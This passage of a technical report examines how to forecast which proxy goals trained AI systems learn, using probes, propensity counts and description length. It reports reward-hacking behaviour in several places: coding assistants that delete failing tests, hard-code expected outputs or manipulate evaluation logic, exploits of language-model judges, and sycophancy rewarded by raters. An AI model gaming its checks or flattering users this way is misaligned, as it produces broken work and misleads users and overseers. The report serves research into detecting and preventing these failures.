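# Using measures of feature availability to forecast proxy goals in trained agents and assistants

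## What is to be forecast, and what availability means

Developers train most AI systems on a signal that only approximates what they want, such as labels, human ratings or the results of automatic checks. The signal matches what they want in most training cases, so a system can score well while learning a substitute that merely correlates with the signal, such as relying on a surface cue, seeking raters' approval or using a trick to pass the check. There are many examples of this, but it is much less clear whether anyone can predict which substitute a particular model will learn. This report examines a proposal to measure, before training, how easily the model can learn each one.

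Developers might train a coding assistant by giving it programming tasks, running its programs against a set of tests, and rewarding it when the tests pass. They want correct programs. On nearly every training task, the goals "write a correct program" and "make the tests pass" lead to the same behaviour, because writing a correct program is the ordinary way to make tests pass. On a few tasks, however, the assistant can pass the tests without writing a correct program. If the tests cover only three inputs, a program that looks up the three expected outputs will pass. If the assistant has permission to edit the test file, it can pass by deleting the tests that fail.

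The *intended objective* is what the developers want the trained system to pursue, which here is correct programs. Passing tests is a *proxy goal*. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy goal as one for which the best behaviour is similar to the best behaviour for the true goal in most training situations, but radically different in some new ones. A *separating case* is a task where the two goals call for different behaviour, like the one with three test inputs.

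"Pursue" needs some care, since nobody can look up a model's goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "behavioral objective" for the reward that an agent appears to optimize. The paper's best-known agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it must reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end. Both "move right" and "move to the end wall" fit that behaviour, so the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept moving right every time it got there. In practice, forecasting a proxy goal means forecasting what the trained system will do on separating cases.

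### Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization

Two different failures can leave the coding assistant working for the tests instead of for correct programs.

*Reward hacking* means earning high reward through a flaw in the reward signal without doing the intended task. The formal version needs the notion of a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the policy is the model itself, which takes a prompt and assigns probabilities to possible responses. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect to collect. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

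$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. Suppose one version of the assistant writes correct programs for 90% of tasks and passes the tests on those same tasks. Another version deletes every failing test, so it passes on every task even though most of its programs don't work. The second version scores higher on the tests, so a reward for passing them is hackable.

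Almost every reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all probabilistic policies are allowed, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant. Their result establishes that a worse policy with a higher score exists. Because they assume nothing about how training moves from one policy to another, it doesn't establish whether a given model, trained in a given way, will reach such a policy.

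Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a definition closer to practice, in which a proxy must correlate with the true reward on behaviour sampled from some base policy. This excludes rewards that nobody would have chosen to optimize. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the base policy, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their condition. For the coding assistant, the natural base policy is the model before reinforcement learning. Its ordinary programs pass tests mostly when they are correct, and hacking would mean that optimizing for the tests makes it write fewer correct programs than before.

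The term *goal misgeneralization* comes from Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which describes how a system can pursue an undesired goal even when its specification, including the reward, is correct. Langosco and colleagues say the failure occurs in new situations, where the agent keeps its capabilities but acts as if it were optimizing some other reward, and so scores badly on the intended one. They distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent flounders.

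To see the difference in the coding assistant, suppose that every training task came with tests so thorough that only correct programs passed and earned reward, and that the assistant could not edit the test file. The assistant could still have learned the goal "make the tests pass", since nothing in training counted against it. If a user then gives it a project with two thin tests and full editing rights, and it writes code that satisfies those two tests and little else, the failure is goal misgeneralization. It would have been reward hacking if the thin tests and editing rights had been present during training and the assistant had earned reward by exploiting them.

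According to Langosco and colleagues, unintended behaviour scores highly on the training reward when that reward is misspecified, and poorly when a goal misgeneralizes. This criterion is easy to apply to CoinRun, where the coin is the reward in every level. It is harder to apply to the assistant, because one has to decide what "the training reward" means on a project that was never in training. If it means "the tests in the project pass", deleting tests scores full marks, so the developers' specification was wrong. If it means "the program passes a thorough set of tests", deleting tests scores poorly, so the specification was fine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can also occur in one system.

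For forecasting, the more useful difference between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization is where the evidence appears. An assistant that hacks its reward does so during training, when a monitor can count the cases. A misgeneralized goal can produce exactly the behaviour the developers wanted throughout training.

### How the signal reaches the model

In supervised learning, or training by labels, each example comes with its answer, so the model never has to come up with the answer itself. Training adjusts the model to make that answer more probable.

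Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. In the version that uses human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model (the *reward model*) to predict which answer people prefer, and the assistant then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and here approval clearly takes the place of quality.

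Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a check, such as a test suite for code or a comparison with the known answer in mathematics. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes this as an attempt to prevent reward model hacking. But models can hack these checks too. In coding, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites models that manipulated the evaluation logic or exploited the software that runs the tests. Where no rule can check the answer, developers often use another language model as the judge, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) notes that such judges can accept a lone "{" as a correct solution.

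A single sampled attempt at a task is a *rollout*. Much of the work on forecasting uses one particular recipe for turning graded rollouts into changes to the model, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the company DeepSeek introduced with its DeepSeek-Math model. For each prompt the policy produces a group of $G$ rollouts and the grader gives each a reward $R^i$, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The *advantage* of rollout $i$, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it, is

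$$A_i = \frac{R^i - \bar{R}}{s_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and rollouts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Many versions of this training add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

So each attempt is scored relative to the other attempts at the same task. Lyu and colleagues use groups of eight, for which a passing attempt has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$ when a share $q$ of the group passes. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.5. If six pass, each of them has an advantage of about 0.54. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the model learns little from the prompt.

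GRPO computes advantages from the grader's verdicts alone, so a program that looks up the expected outputs gets the same advantage as an honest solution would. If the other seven attempts at the task failed, that advantage is 2.5. GRPO can amplify an exploit only after the policy has produced it, because only sampled rollouts receive an advantage.

### Predictivity and availability

One obvious reason a model might learn the proxy instead of the intended objective, even when both fit the training data, is that the proxy fits better. *Predictivity* is how reliably a feature indicates the label or reward in training. If the tests pass 50 incorrect programs and fail 20 correct ones out of 10,000, correctness agrees with the reward on 99.3% of programs. Passing the tests agrees with it on 100%, because the tests determine the reward. More training data of the same kind won't remove this advantage.

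But the edge is tiny, and predictivity alone does not explain well what models learn. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, list cases in which networks rely on one of two equally predictive features, or even on the less predictive one. Image classifiers, for instance, tend to use texture where people use shape, which works on most photographs but might fail on a hairless cat whose wrinkled skin resembles an elephant's. To explain such preferences, Hermann and colleagues introduced *availability*, which covers whatever makes a model rely on a feature more than the feature's statistical link to the label would justify. The more available a feature is, the more easily the model can find it in the input and use it. Their synthetic data lets them set the two quantities separately. Predictivity is the probability that the feature's sign matches the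 label, while availability depends on how strongly the feature is amplified in the input and how deeply it is embedded by a nonlinear transformation. A model can rely on the less predictive feature if that feature is available enough.

Langosco and colleagues suggested something similar about goals. They thought proxies tend to be easier to learn than the intended objective, either because they depend on simpler features or because they are rewarded more often. They also thought that goal misgeneralization depends mostly on whether the inductive biases of the model and training algorithm favour the proxy. They left for future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn.

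That claim holds only as a tendency, because availability can also favour what the developers want. For a model already trained on a lot of ordinary code, writing a plain sorting function may be easier than working out how to fool the test harness.

### Reading a cue and producing an exploit

Availability covers two properties that researchers measure in different ways.

*Extractability* is availability on the input side, meaning how easily one can read a feature from the model's internal representations. Researchers measure it with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For the coding assistant, the *target feature* is whether a program works on every valid input, and a *proxy feature* is whether it passes the visible tests. If a simple probe detects the proxy feature well but the target feature poorly, the proxy feature is more extractable.

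*Propensity* measures availability in the model's outputs. It is how often the model produces a given exploit before the training run in question. It can be measured without access to the model's internals, by sampling the *starting policy* many times on the training tasks and counting how often it deletes a test or hard-codes an output.

A model can represent a feature well and rarely or never act on it. An assistant might know which file holds the tests and never edit it. A lone "{" is one of the simplest possible answers, and any model that reads text can recognize it. Yet when Lyu and colleagues sampled a small language model 174,760 times on mathematics problems, only 19 responses fell into any of the 14 families of degenerate answers they tracked, which included bare symbols.

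Which of the two matters more should depend on how the training signal reaches the model. In supervised learning, every example supplies its label whatever the model would have said. The features the model uses to predict that label can vary, so extractability is the natural thing to measure. In reinforcement learning, the reward applies only to behaviour the policy has sampled, so a cue that the model reads easily may go unused because no rollout acts on it. The division isn't strict, since a policy also has to recognize the situations in which an exploit will work.

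The evidence is divided in the same way. Most of the early work studies extractability in classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen, for example, found in 2020 that when two image features were equally predictive, networks usually favoured the one that was easier to decode before training. Most of the 2026 forecasts of reward hacking start from propensity. Lyu and colleagues, for example, multiply propensity by the grader's error rate to get what they call exposure. Success with one measure is therefore weak evidence that the other will work.

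### Which, whether and when

A developer about to train the coding assistant could ask for three different forecasts.

Forecasting *which* proxy wins means ranking the candidates, such as whether an assistant that cheats is more likely to hard-code outputs or delete tests. Lyu and colleagues define the winner as the first pattern whose exploitation passes a set threshold. A developer can learn from a correct forecast which loophole to close, but not whether any cheating will occur.

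Forecasting *whether* a model will exploit any proxy requires an absolute level of availability. A ranking always has a top entry, even in a run that ends with no exploitation, so a forecaster needs a threshold below which to predict none.

*When* it wins is a question about the *onset*, the training step at which hacking passes a stated threshold. The choice of threshold matters. Deng and colleagues write $H_t$ for the share of rollouts that hack at step $t$ and define

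$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\},$$

the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. Lyu and colleagues set the bar far lower, at a rise of five percentage points in wrong answers that the judge accepts, provided that it shows up in two consecutive evaluations. An onset at step 100 in one study is thus a different event from an onset at step 100 in the other. Deng and colleagues also found that repeated runs of the same recipe reach the threshold at different steps, and that a higher initial hacking rate doesn't necessarily bring an earlier onset. They therefore forecast a distribution of onset times for a whole training recipe.

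All three forecasts make sense for reward hacking, where exploits leave a trace in the rollouts. For goal misgeneralization, it is much harder to determine when the proxy goal was acquired. Two assistants may write identical programs throughout training even if one acquired the goal of passing the tests at step 50 and the other at step 5,000. We could distinguish them only by running separating cases on checkpoints saved during training.

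## Listing the rival goals and counting the cases that separate them

Developers first list the intended objective and the proxy goals that would earn nearly the same reward, because they cannot measure how easily a model will learn a rival goal until they have identified it. They then count the training cases that distinguish each proxy from the objective.

The count treats each goal as a feature that an answer either has or lacks. With one target feature and one proxy feature, every answer falls into one of four cells.

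| Cell | Coding assistant (target: the program is correct; proxy: it passes the tests) | Assistant rated by people (target: the answer is right; proxy: it agrees with the user) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | A correct program passes | The user is right and the assistant agrees |
| Neither | A broken program fails | The user is right and the assistant contradicts them |
| Proxy only | A program with hard-coded outputs passes | The user is wrong and the assistant agrees |
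| Target only | A correct program fails a faulty test | The user is wrong and the assistant corrects them |

In the earlier example, the tests wrongly passed 50 of 10,000 programs and wrongly failed 20. If 7,000 of the programs are correct, the cells hold 6,980 (both), 2,950 (neither), 50 (proxy only) and 20 (target only). Correctness matches the reward only in the first two cells, so its predictivity is 99.3%.

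In the "both" and "neither" cells the two features have the same value, so they match the reward together or miss it together. Any difference in predictivity has to come from the other two cells:

$$\text{pred}(\text{target}) - \text{pred}(\text{proxy}) = \frac{s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{proxy}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers. Among the answers in the "proxy only" and "target only" cells, $s_{\text{target}}$ is the number whose reward matches the target feature, and $s_{\text{proxy}}$ is the number whose reward matches the proxy. In the example $s_{\text{target}}$ is 0 and $s_{\text{proxy}}$ is 70, so correctness trails by 0.7 percentage points. If reviewers corrected the reward on those 70 programs, correctness would lead by 0.7 points instead. The comparison therefore depends on both the number of separating cases and which feature the reward matches in them.

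The counts also depend on which model wrote the programs. If the model never hard-codes an output, the "proxy only" cell will be nearly empty, however bad the tests are. Counting tasks instead of programs avoids this, but then almost every task counts as separating, because some wrong program can nearly always pass a finite set of tests. A developer would want both counts, to see how many tasks have tests that a wrong program could pass and how often the current model writes such programs.

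### When separating cases are too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about how many separating cases it takes to rule out a proxy when the reward is correct in all of them. Their setting is reinforcement learning in *levels*, such as maze layouts. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable return on the true goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels is $C$-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing. This share rises to $\beta$ in deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

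If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training could return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short on the true goal there. One such policy pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$.

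Suppose a simulated mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 9,950 of 10,000 training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner, and never comes across cheese placed elsewhere, averages 0.995. If training can stop at any average within 0.01 of a perfect score, it can produce this mouse. In new mazes where the cheese is elsewhere 90% of the time, the same mouse averages 0.1.

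This result shows what is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they don't model inductive bias, and a mouse that seeks the cheese is also within the tolerance. A measure of availability would have to predict which of the two mice training produces.

Their remedy is to change the training objective to minimax regret. *Regret* is the best return achievable in a level minus the policy's return. During training, an adversary chooses levels to maximize regret while the policy learns to minimize it. Against the mouse that runs to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the mouse's regret is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that every policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy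 has zero regret in every level. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture.

The guarantee holds only if training can reach the levels that separate the goals and the reward is correct on those levels. If a coding assistant's reward is the test result, deleting the tests earns full reward and so has no regret, which means an adversary would not flag it.

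Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried the remedy in three small grid worlds, with $\alpha$ between 0.001% and 10%. One is the corner maze, and another is a maze where the proxy is a dish that usually holds the cheese. In the third, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and the training levels have so few keys that hoarding them does no harm. Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels produced the wrong goal in the corner and key worlds until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the dish world, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun. The tenfold difference between the two cheese mazes suggests that the share of separating levels isn't the only factor. A fixed corner may be easier to learn than a dish, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure this.

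The regret-based methods mostly did better. One stores high-regret levels and replays them, and another also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all versions learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were separating. When the researchers supplied the exact maximum return for each level, the editing method learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every nonzero share of separating levels they tried. In practice nobody can supply that number, so the algorithm has to use the highest return it has seen so far. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in the key world, because levels with few chests rarely produced a high return by chance and their estimated regret stayed low.

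### Where the candidates come from

Each maze has one obvious proxy, but a real assistant has many, and developers find them in several places. The easiest source is a catalogue of known grader flaws, such as the 14 families of degenerate answers that Lyu and colleagues tracked.

When the grader is a reward model, developers can test it directly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) remained despite earlier attempts to remove them. It also found biases toward the styles of particular models and toward the order in which answers appear. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates the search for such biases. From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, it produced six candidate mechanisms, including redundant elaboration,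 prestigious language and quantified uncertainty.

Developers can also search the human ratings before they train a reward model. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) do this without a preset list of features. They represent the difference between two answers as a vector, then train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each vector using about four active features out of 32. A language model describes each feature after reading pairs of answers in which that feature is strong. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

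In Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers from two models, headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 14 points. Movva and colleagues flag this feature as a reward-hacking risk, because a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty when raters only wanted a helpful answer.

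They also distinguish *measurable* preferences, which concern features that differ between the paired answers, from *expressed* preferences, which concern features that predict the choice. If both answers in every pair have headings, developers can't learn from any number of votes whether raters like headings. They can check whether a feature differs within pairs before paying for any ratings.

The same kind of search works when the judge is a language model. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), a sparse autoencoder yielded over four times as many interpretable features as a standard statistical decomposition.

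### How well approval-related features predict ratings

Agreement with the user became a leading candidate for a proxy goal after Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, then fitted a regression to the raters' choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but the raters also rewarded truthfulness.

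Their regression couldn't show whether raters liked agreement for its own sake or because users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by having a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether it agreed where it should have corrected or qualified the user's claim. The last two columns below are calculated from their percentages.

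| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Preferred answer was less agreeable | Pairs where exactly one answer agreed inappropriately | Share of those pairs in which raters preferred that answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 15.2% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 13.1% | 50% |

Predicting that raters will prefer the more agreeable answer, and guessing at random when the two are equally agreeable, matches their choices 55% of the time in HH-RLHF, 54% in Chatbot Arena and 51% in Community Alignment, so agreement alone is a weak predictor. The pairs that matter for the forecast are those where only one answer agreed inappropriately. In these pairs, raters leaned toward that answer in two datasets and were evenly split in the third.

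The averages combine results that vary widely by dataset and type of claim. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. For valid factual claims, it had an advantage of more than 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. Those raters were right to prefer agreement, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on their choices may still learn a broader association between agreement and reward. Such cases add to the "both" cell, which rewards the proxy as often as the target.

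Length is a more consistent predictor of raters' choices. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) gives each trait a score that is positive when raters favour it. In three collections of ratings, verbosity scored 0.34, 0.16 and 0.26, and structured formatting scored 0.23, 0.17 and 0.09. Politeness scored about 0.15 in two of the collections and close to zero in the third. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between raters' choices and either politeness (−0.007) or sentiment (0.017). A plausible proxy may barely predict raters' choices in a given dataset, in which case developers can move it down their list of rival goals.

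These features also overlap, so the estimate for any one of them is hard to interpret. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized fine-tuning, sycophancy predicted people's preferences on three measures. All three associations shrank after controlling for length, but they remained statistically significant. Some of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore probably a preference for longer answers, and the estimate for either will change depending on which other features are in the regression.

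Even a long list of features leaves much of the raters' behaviour unexplained. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted scored 0.672 on average at predicting choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.766, so it was using information that the list didn't contain.

### Rivals that nobody listed

Asking raters what they care about will not produce a complete list of rival goals. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they valued in AI answers with their later ratings of 29,347 answers. The survey covered attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, but not features such as length, formatting and refusal language. These omitted features were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures designed to capture the surveyed attributes.

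When developers suppress a listed rival goal, the model may also shift to an unlisted one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with GRPO against a reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the penalty a success.

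Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it onto another feature, even if the evaluators know the true reward of every answer. Their proof changes only the reference policy, which training starts from and penalizes drifting away from, and keeps the answers and both versions of the reward the same. The scores are identical, but optimization removes the bias under one reference policy and moves it onto another feature under another. The predictivities above also come from fixed sets of answers, so we cannot use them to predict which feature a policy will move to under optimization pressure.

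Developers can tell the outcomes apart by tracking several features at once in the trained policy's answers. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind. Even complete evidence would establish only, in their words, "no substitution within the measured panel". Minimax-regret training needs no panel, because its adversary searches for high regret without knowing the proxy, but the reward must be right in the cases that separate the rival goals.

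Counting the cases that separate the rival goals is the hard part for an assistant rated by people, because a preference dataset records which answer the rater chose but usually not which answer was true. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because the text representations they use are unlikely to encode correctness. Their method can therefore detect that raters like headings, but it is poorly suited to detecting that they like a particular kind of falsehood.

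Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to fill in the missing labels, and it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items. Separating pairs are rare enough for the remaining 8% to matter. If the grader made errors at that rate independently on the two answers in a pair, about 15% of pairs whose answers deserved the same label would appear to differ, which is about as many as the study counted in HH-RLHF. The true number of pairs wrongly counted as different is probably lower, since both answers respond to the same claim and the errors should often coincide. Errors unrelated to the raters' choices would also pull the 58% in the table toward 50%, so the real preference for inappropriate agreement could be higher than 58%.

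More ratings of the same kind won't supply the labels either. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, pairs of answers to 266 common misconceptions. One answer corrected the misconception with an explanation, and the other endorsed it convincingly. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

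So the truth labels have to come from people who can check the answers, which is expensive. Developers can reduce the cost by labelling agreement first, which is much easier. The experts then need to check only the pairs in which one answer agrees with the user more than the other, because only those pairs can set truth against agreement. By Bhattacharjee and colleagues' count, these make up about 60% of the pairs in HH-RLHF and 30% in Community Alignment.

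## Measuring how easily a model can extract each feature

Developers who have paid for truth labels on separating cases can also use those labels to train probes that measure how easily a model can extract each rival feature.

The developers run a set of inputs through the model and record its activations at one layer, which gives a vector $x$ for each input. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, then computes

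$$P(\text{feature present} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

### From labelled examples to a comparison

The first step is to choose the examples, and ordinary training data is a poor choice. In the earlier set of 10,000 programs, correctness and passing the tests coincide on 9,930, so a probe meant to detect correctness could score 99.3% by detecting passing instead.

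In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) avoid this by varying one feature while the other stays absent. They train one classifier to tell "proxy only" examples from "neither" examples, which measures the proxy, and another to tell "target only" from "neither", which measures the target. They found "target only" examples hard to generate in natural language. Such examples are also rare in code, since each one is a correct program that fails a faulty test. A developer can instead compare correct programs that pass the test with hard-coded programs that pass it, so that the proxy is present in both groups.

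Developers should probe the checkpoint from just before the training run in question. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that training makes the feature it rewards easier to decode and irrelevant features harder to decode. A probe on the finished model would therefore partly measure the outcome the developers wanted to forecast.

The developers also have to choose which layer to probe. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trains a separate probe at every layer, while *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) picks the layer with the best cross-validated AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random example with the feature higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Finally, the developers train the same kind of probe on the same number of examples for each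 feature, and compare the results on unseen examples.

### Accuracy, untrained networks and learning speed

Accuracy on unseen examples is the simplest measure. Using it with a linear probe assumes that the features a model will pick up most readily each lie along a single direction in its activations. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* gives a reason to keep the probe linear: a more flexible classifier could succeed through complicated boundaries that don't correspond to any such direction. But *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a linear probe's failure shows only that the feature isn't linearly decodable at that layer.

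Accuracy also stops being informative near the top of the scale. If the probes for correctness and for passing tests both score 99%, the developer can't use accuracy to rank the two features, even if one stands out far more clearly than the other.

Hermann and Lampinen measured decodability in untrained image networks. They gave randomly initialized AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks pictures of coloured, textured shapes, froze the networks, and trained linear decoders on their upper layers. In both architectures, colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. When the pictures showed large letters made of small letters, a decoder on one layer of AlexNet could identify each letter, large or small, more than 60% of the time, compared with about 25% for ResNet-50 and 4.3% for guessing.

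This measure assumes that the architecture favours some features before training. Developers don't start an assistant's final training from random weights, so for them the pretrained checkpoint replaces the untrained network. A copy with random weights is still a useful baseline. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for each word's part of speech. The probe scored 97.8% on the trained model and 95.7% on a copy whose upper layers were random, so most of its success didn't depend on anything those layers had learned.

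Another measure is the number of labelled examples a probe needs to reach a set accuracy. This is closer to what training does, since fine-tuning can probably find a feature early if a probe can find it from 50 examples. But which feature counts as easier to extract can depend on the chosen accuracy. A probe for the proxy might need fewer examples than a probe for the target to reach 80%, but more to reach 95%.

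### Description length

Voita and Titov's measure avoids that choice by adding up performance over the whole learning curve. They imagine a sender who has the inputs and their labels, and who must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the inputs. If both use the same probe, sending a label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigned to that label. A label assigned 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, one assigned 50% takes 1 bit, and one assigned 1% takes 6.6 bits.

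The receiver doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so the *prequential* (or online) code builds it along the way. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any probe. Both sides then train identical probes on those labels and use them to code the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. The total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

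Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ is the number of blocks, $t_i$ is the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. The first term is the code length of the first block, which is sent without a probe.

Suppose a developer has 400 yes-or-no labels for each feature and sends them in three blocks. The costs below are invented.

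| Labels | Probe used | Bits for the proxy | Bits for the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | none | 100 | 100 |
| 101–200 | trained on the first 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 201–400 | trained on the first 200 | 20 | 140 |
| Total | | 150 | 330 |

The first block costs $100 \times \log_2 2 = 100$ bits for either feature. In the second block the proxy costs 0.3 bits per label, as it would if the probe always gave the right label a probability of 81%. The target costs 0.9 bits per label, which corresponds to 54% and is barely better than guessing. The comparison is

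$$\frac{\text{MDL(proxy)}}{\text{MDL(target)}} = \frac{150}{330} \approx 0.45.$$

A ratio below 1 means the proxy is easier to extract.

The ratio depends on the block schedule and the number of labels. Without the first block, which takes the same number of bits for every feature, it would be 50/230, or 0.22. If the developer kept the first block and sent 400 more labels at the final rates of 0.1 and 0.7 bits per label, it would be 190/610, or 0.31. Two ratios are comparable only if the developer computed both in the same way.

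Very large description lengths also need careful interpretation. In one of Lovering and colleagues' tests, a network had to detect whether the first number in a sequence equalled the last. Sending 200,000 such labels took about 398,000 bits, nearly twice as many as sending them without a classifier. Classifiers trained on the early blocks had overfitted and confidently mispredicted labels, which then took many bits to send. Such a value shows that the feature is hard to learn from that much data, but its exact size depends on how badly the classifier overfits.

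Lovering and colleagues also let training change all of the network's weights, which ordinary probing keeps fixed. Their method measures how fast the whole model learns to detect the feature, rather than how easily the feature can already be read from one layer. This is closer to what the forecast needs, but the developer has to fine-tune a fresh copy of the model for every block.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, measured a model's preference between two rules without a probe. They took training data that fitted both rules, extended it with the answers each rule would give on new inputs, and measured which extension the model could encode in fewer nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In one test, the only training example turned 40 copies of one symbol into 40 copies of another, so the model could have learned either to match the number of input symbols or to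 output 40 symbols every time. For one type of recurrent network, the counting answers took 0.01 nats to encode and the fixed answers took 97.51. A convolutional network had the opposite preference, taking more than 592 nats for the counting answers and less than 1.31 for the fixed ones.

A developer could do the same with the coding assistant by answering a set of separating tasks twice, once with correct programs and once with programs that merely pass. This would compare the two goals directly, without the developer having to decide which layer represents them.

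### How one training example affects another

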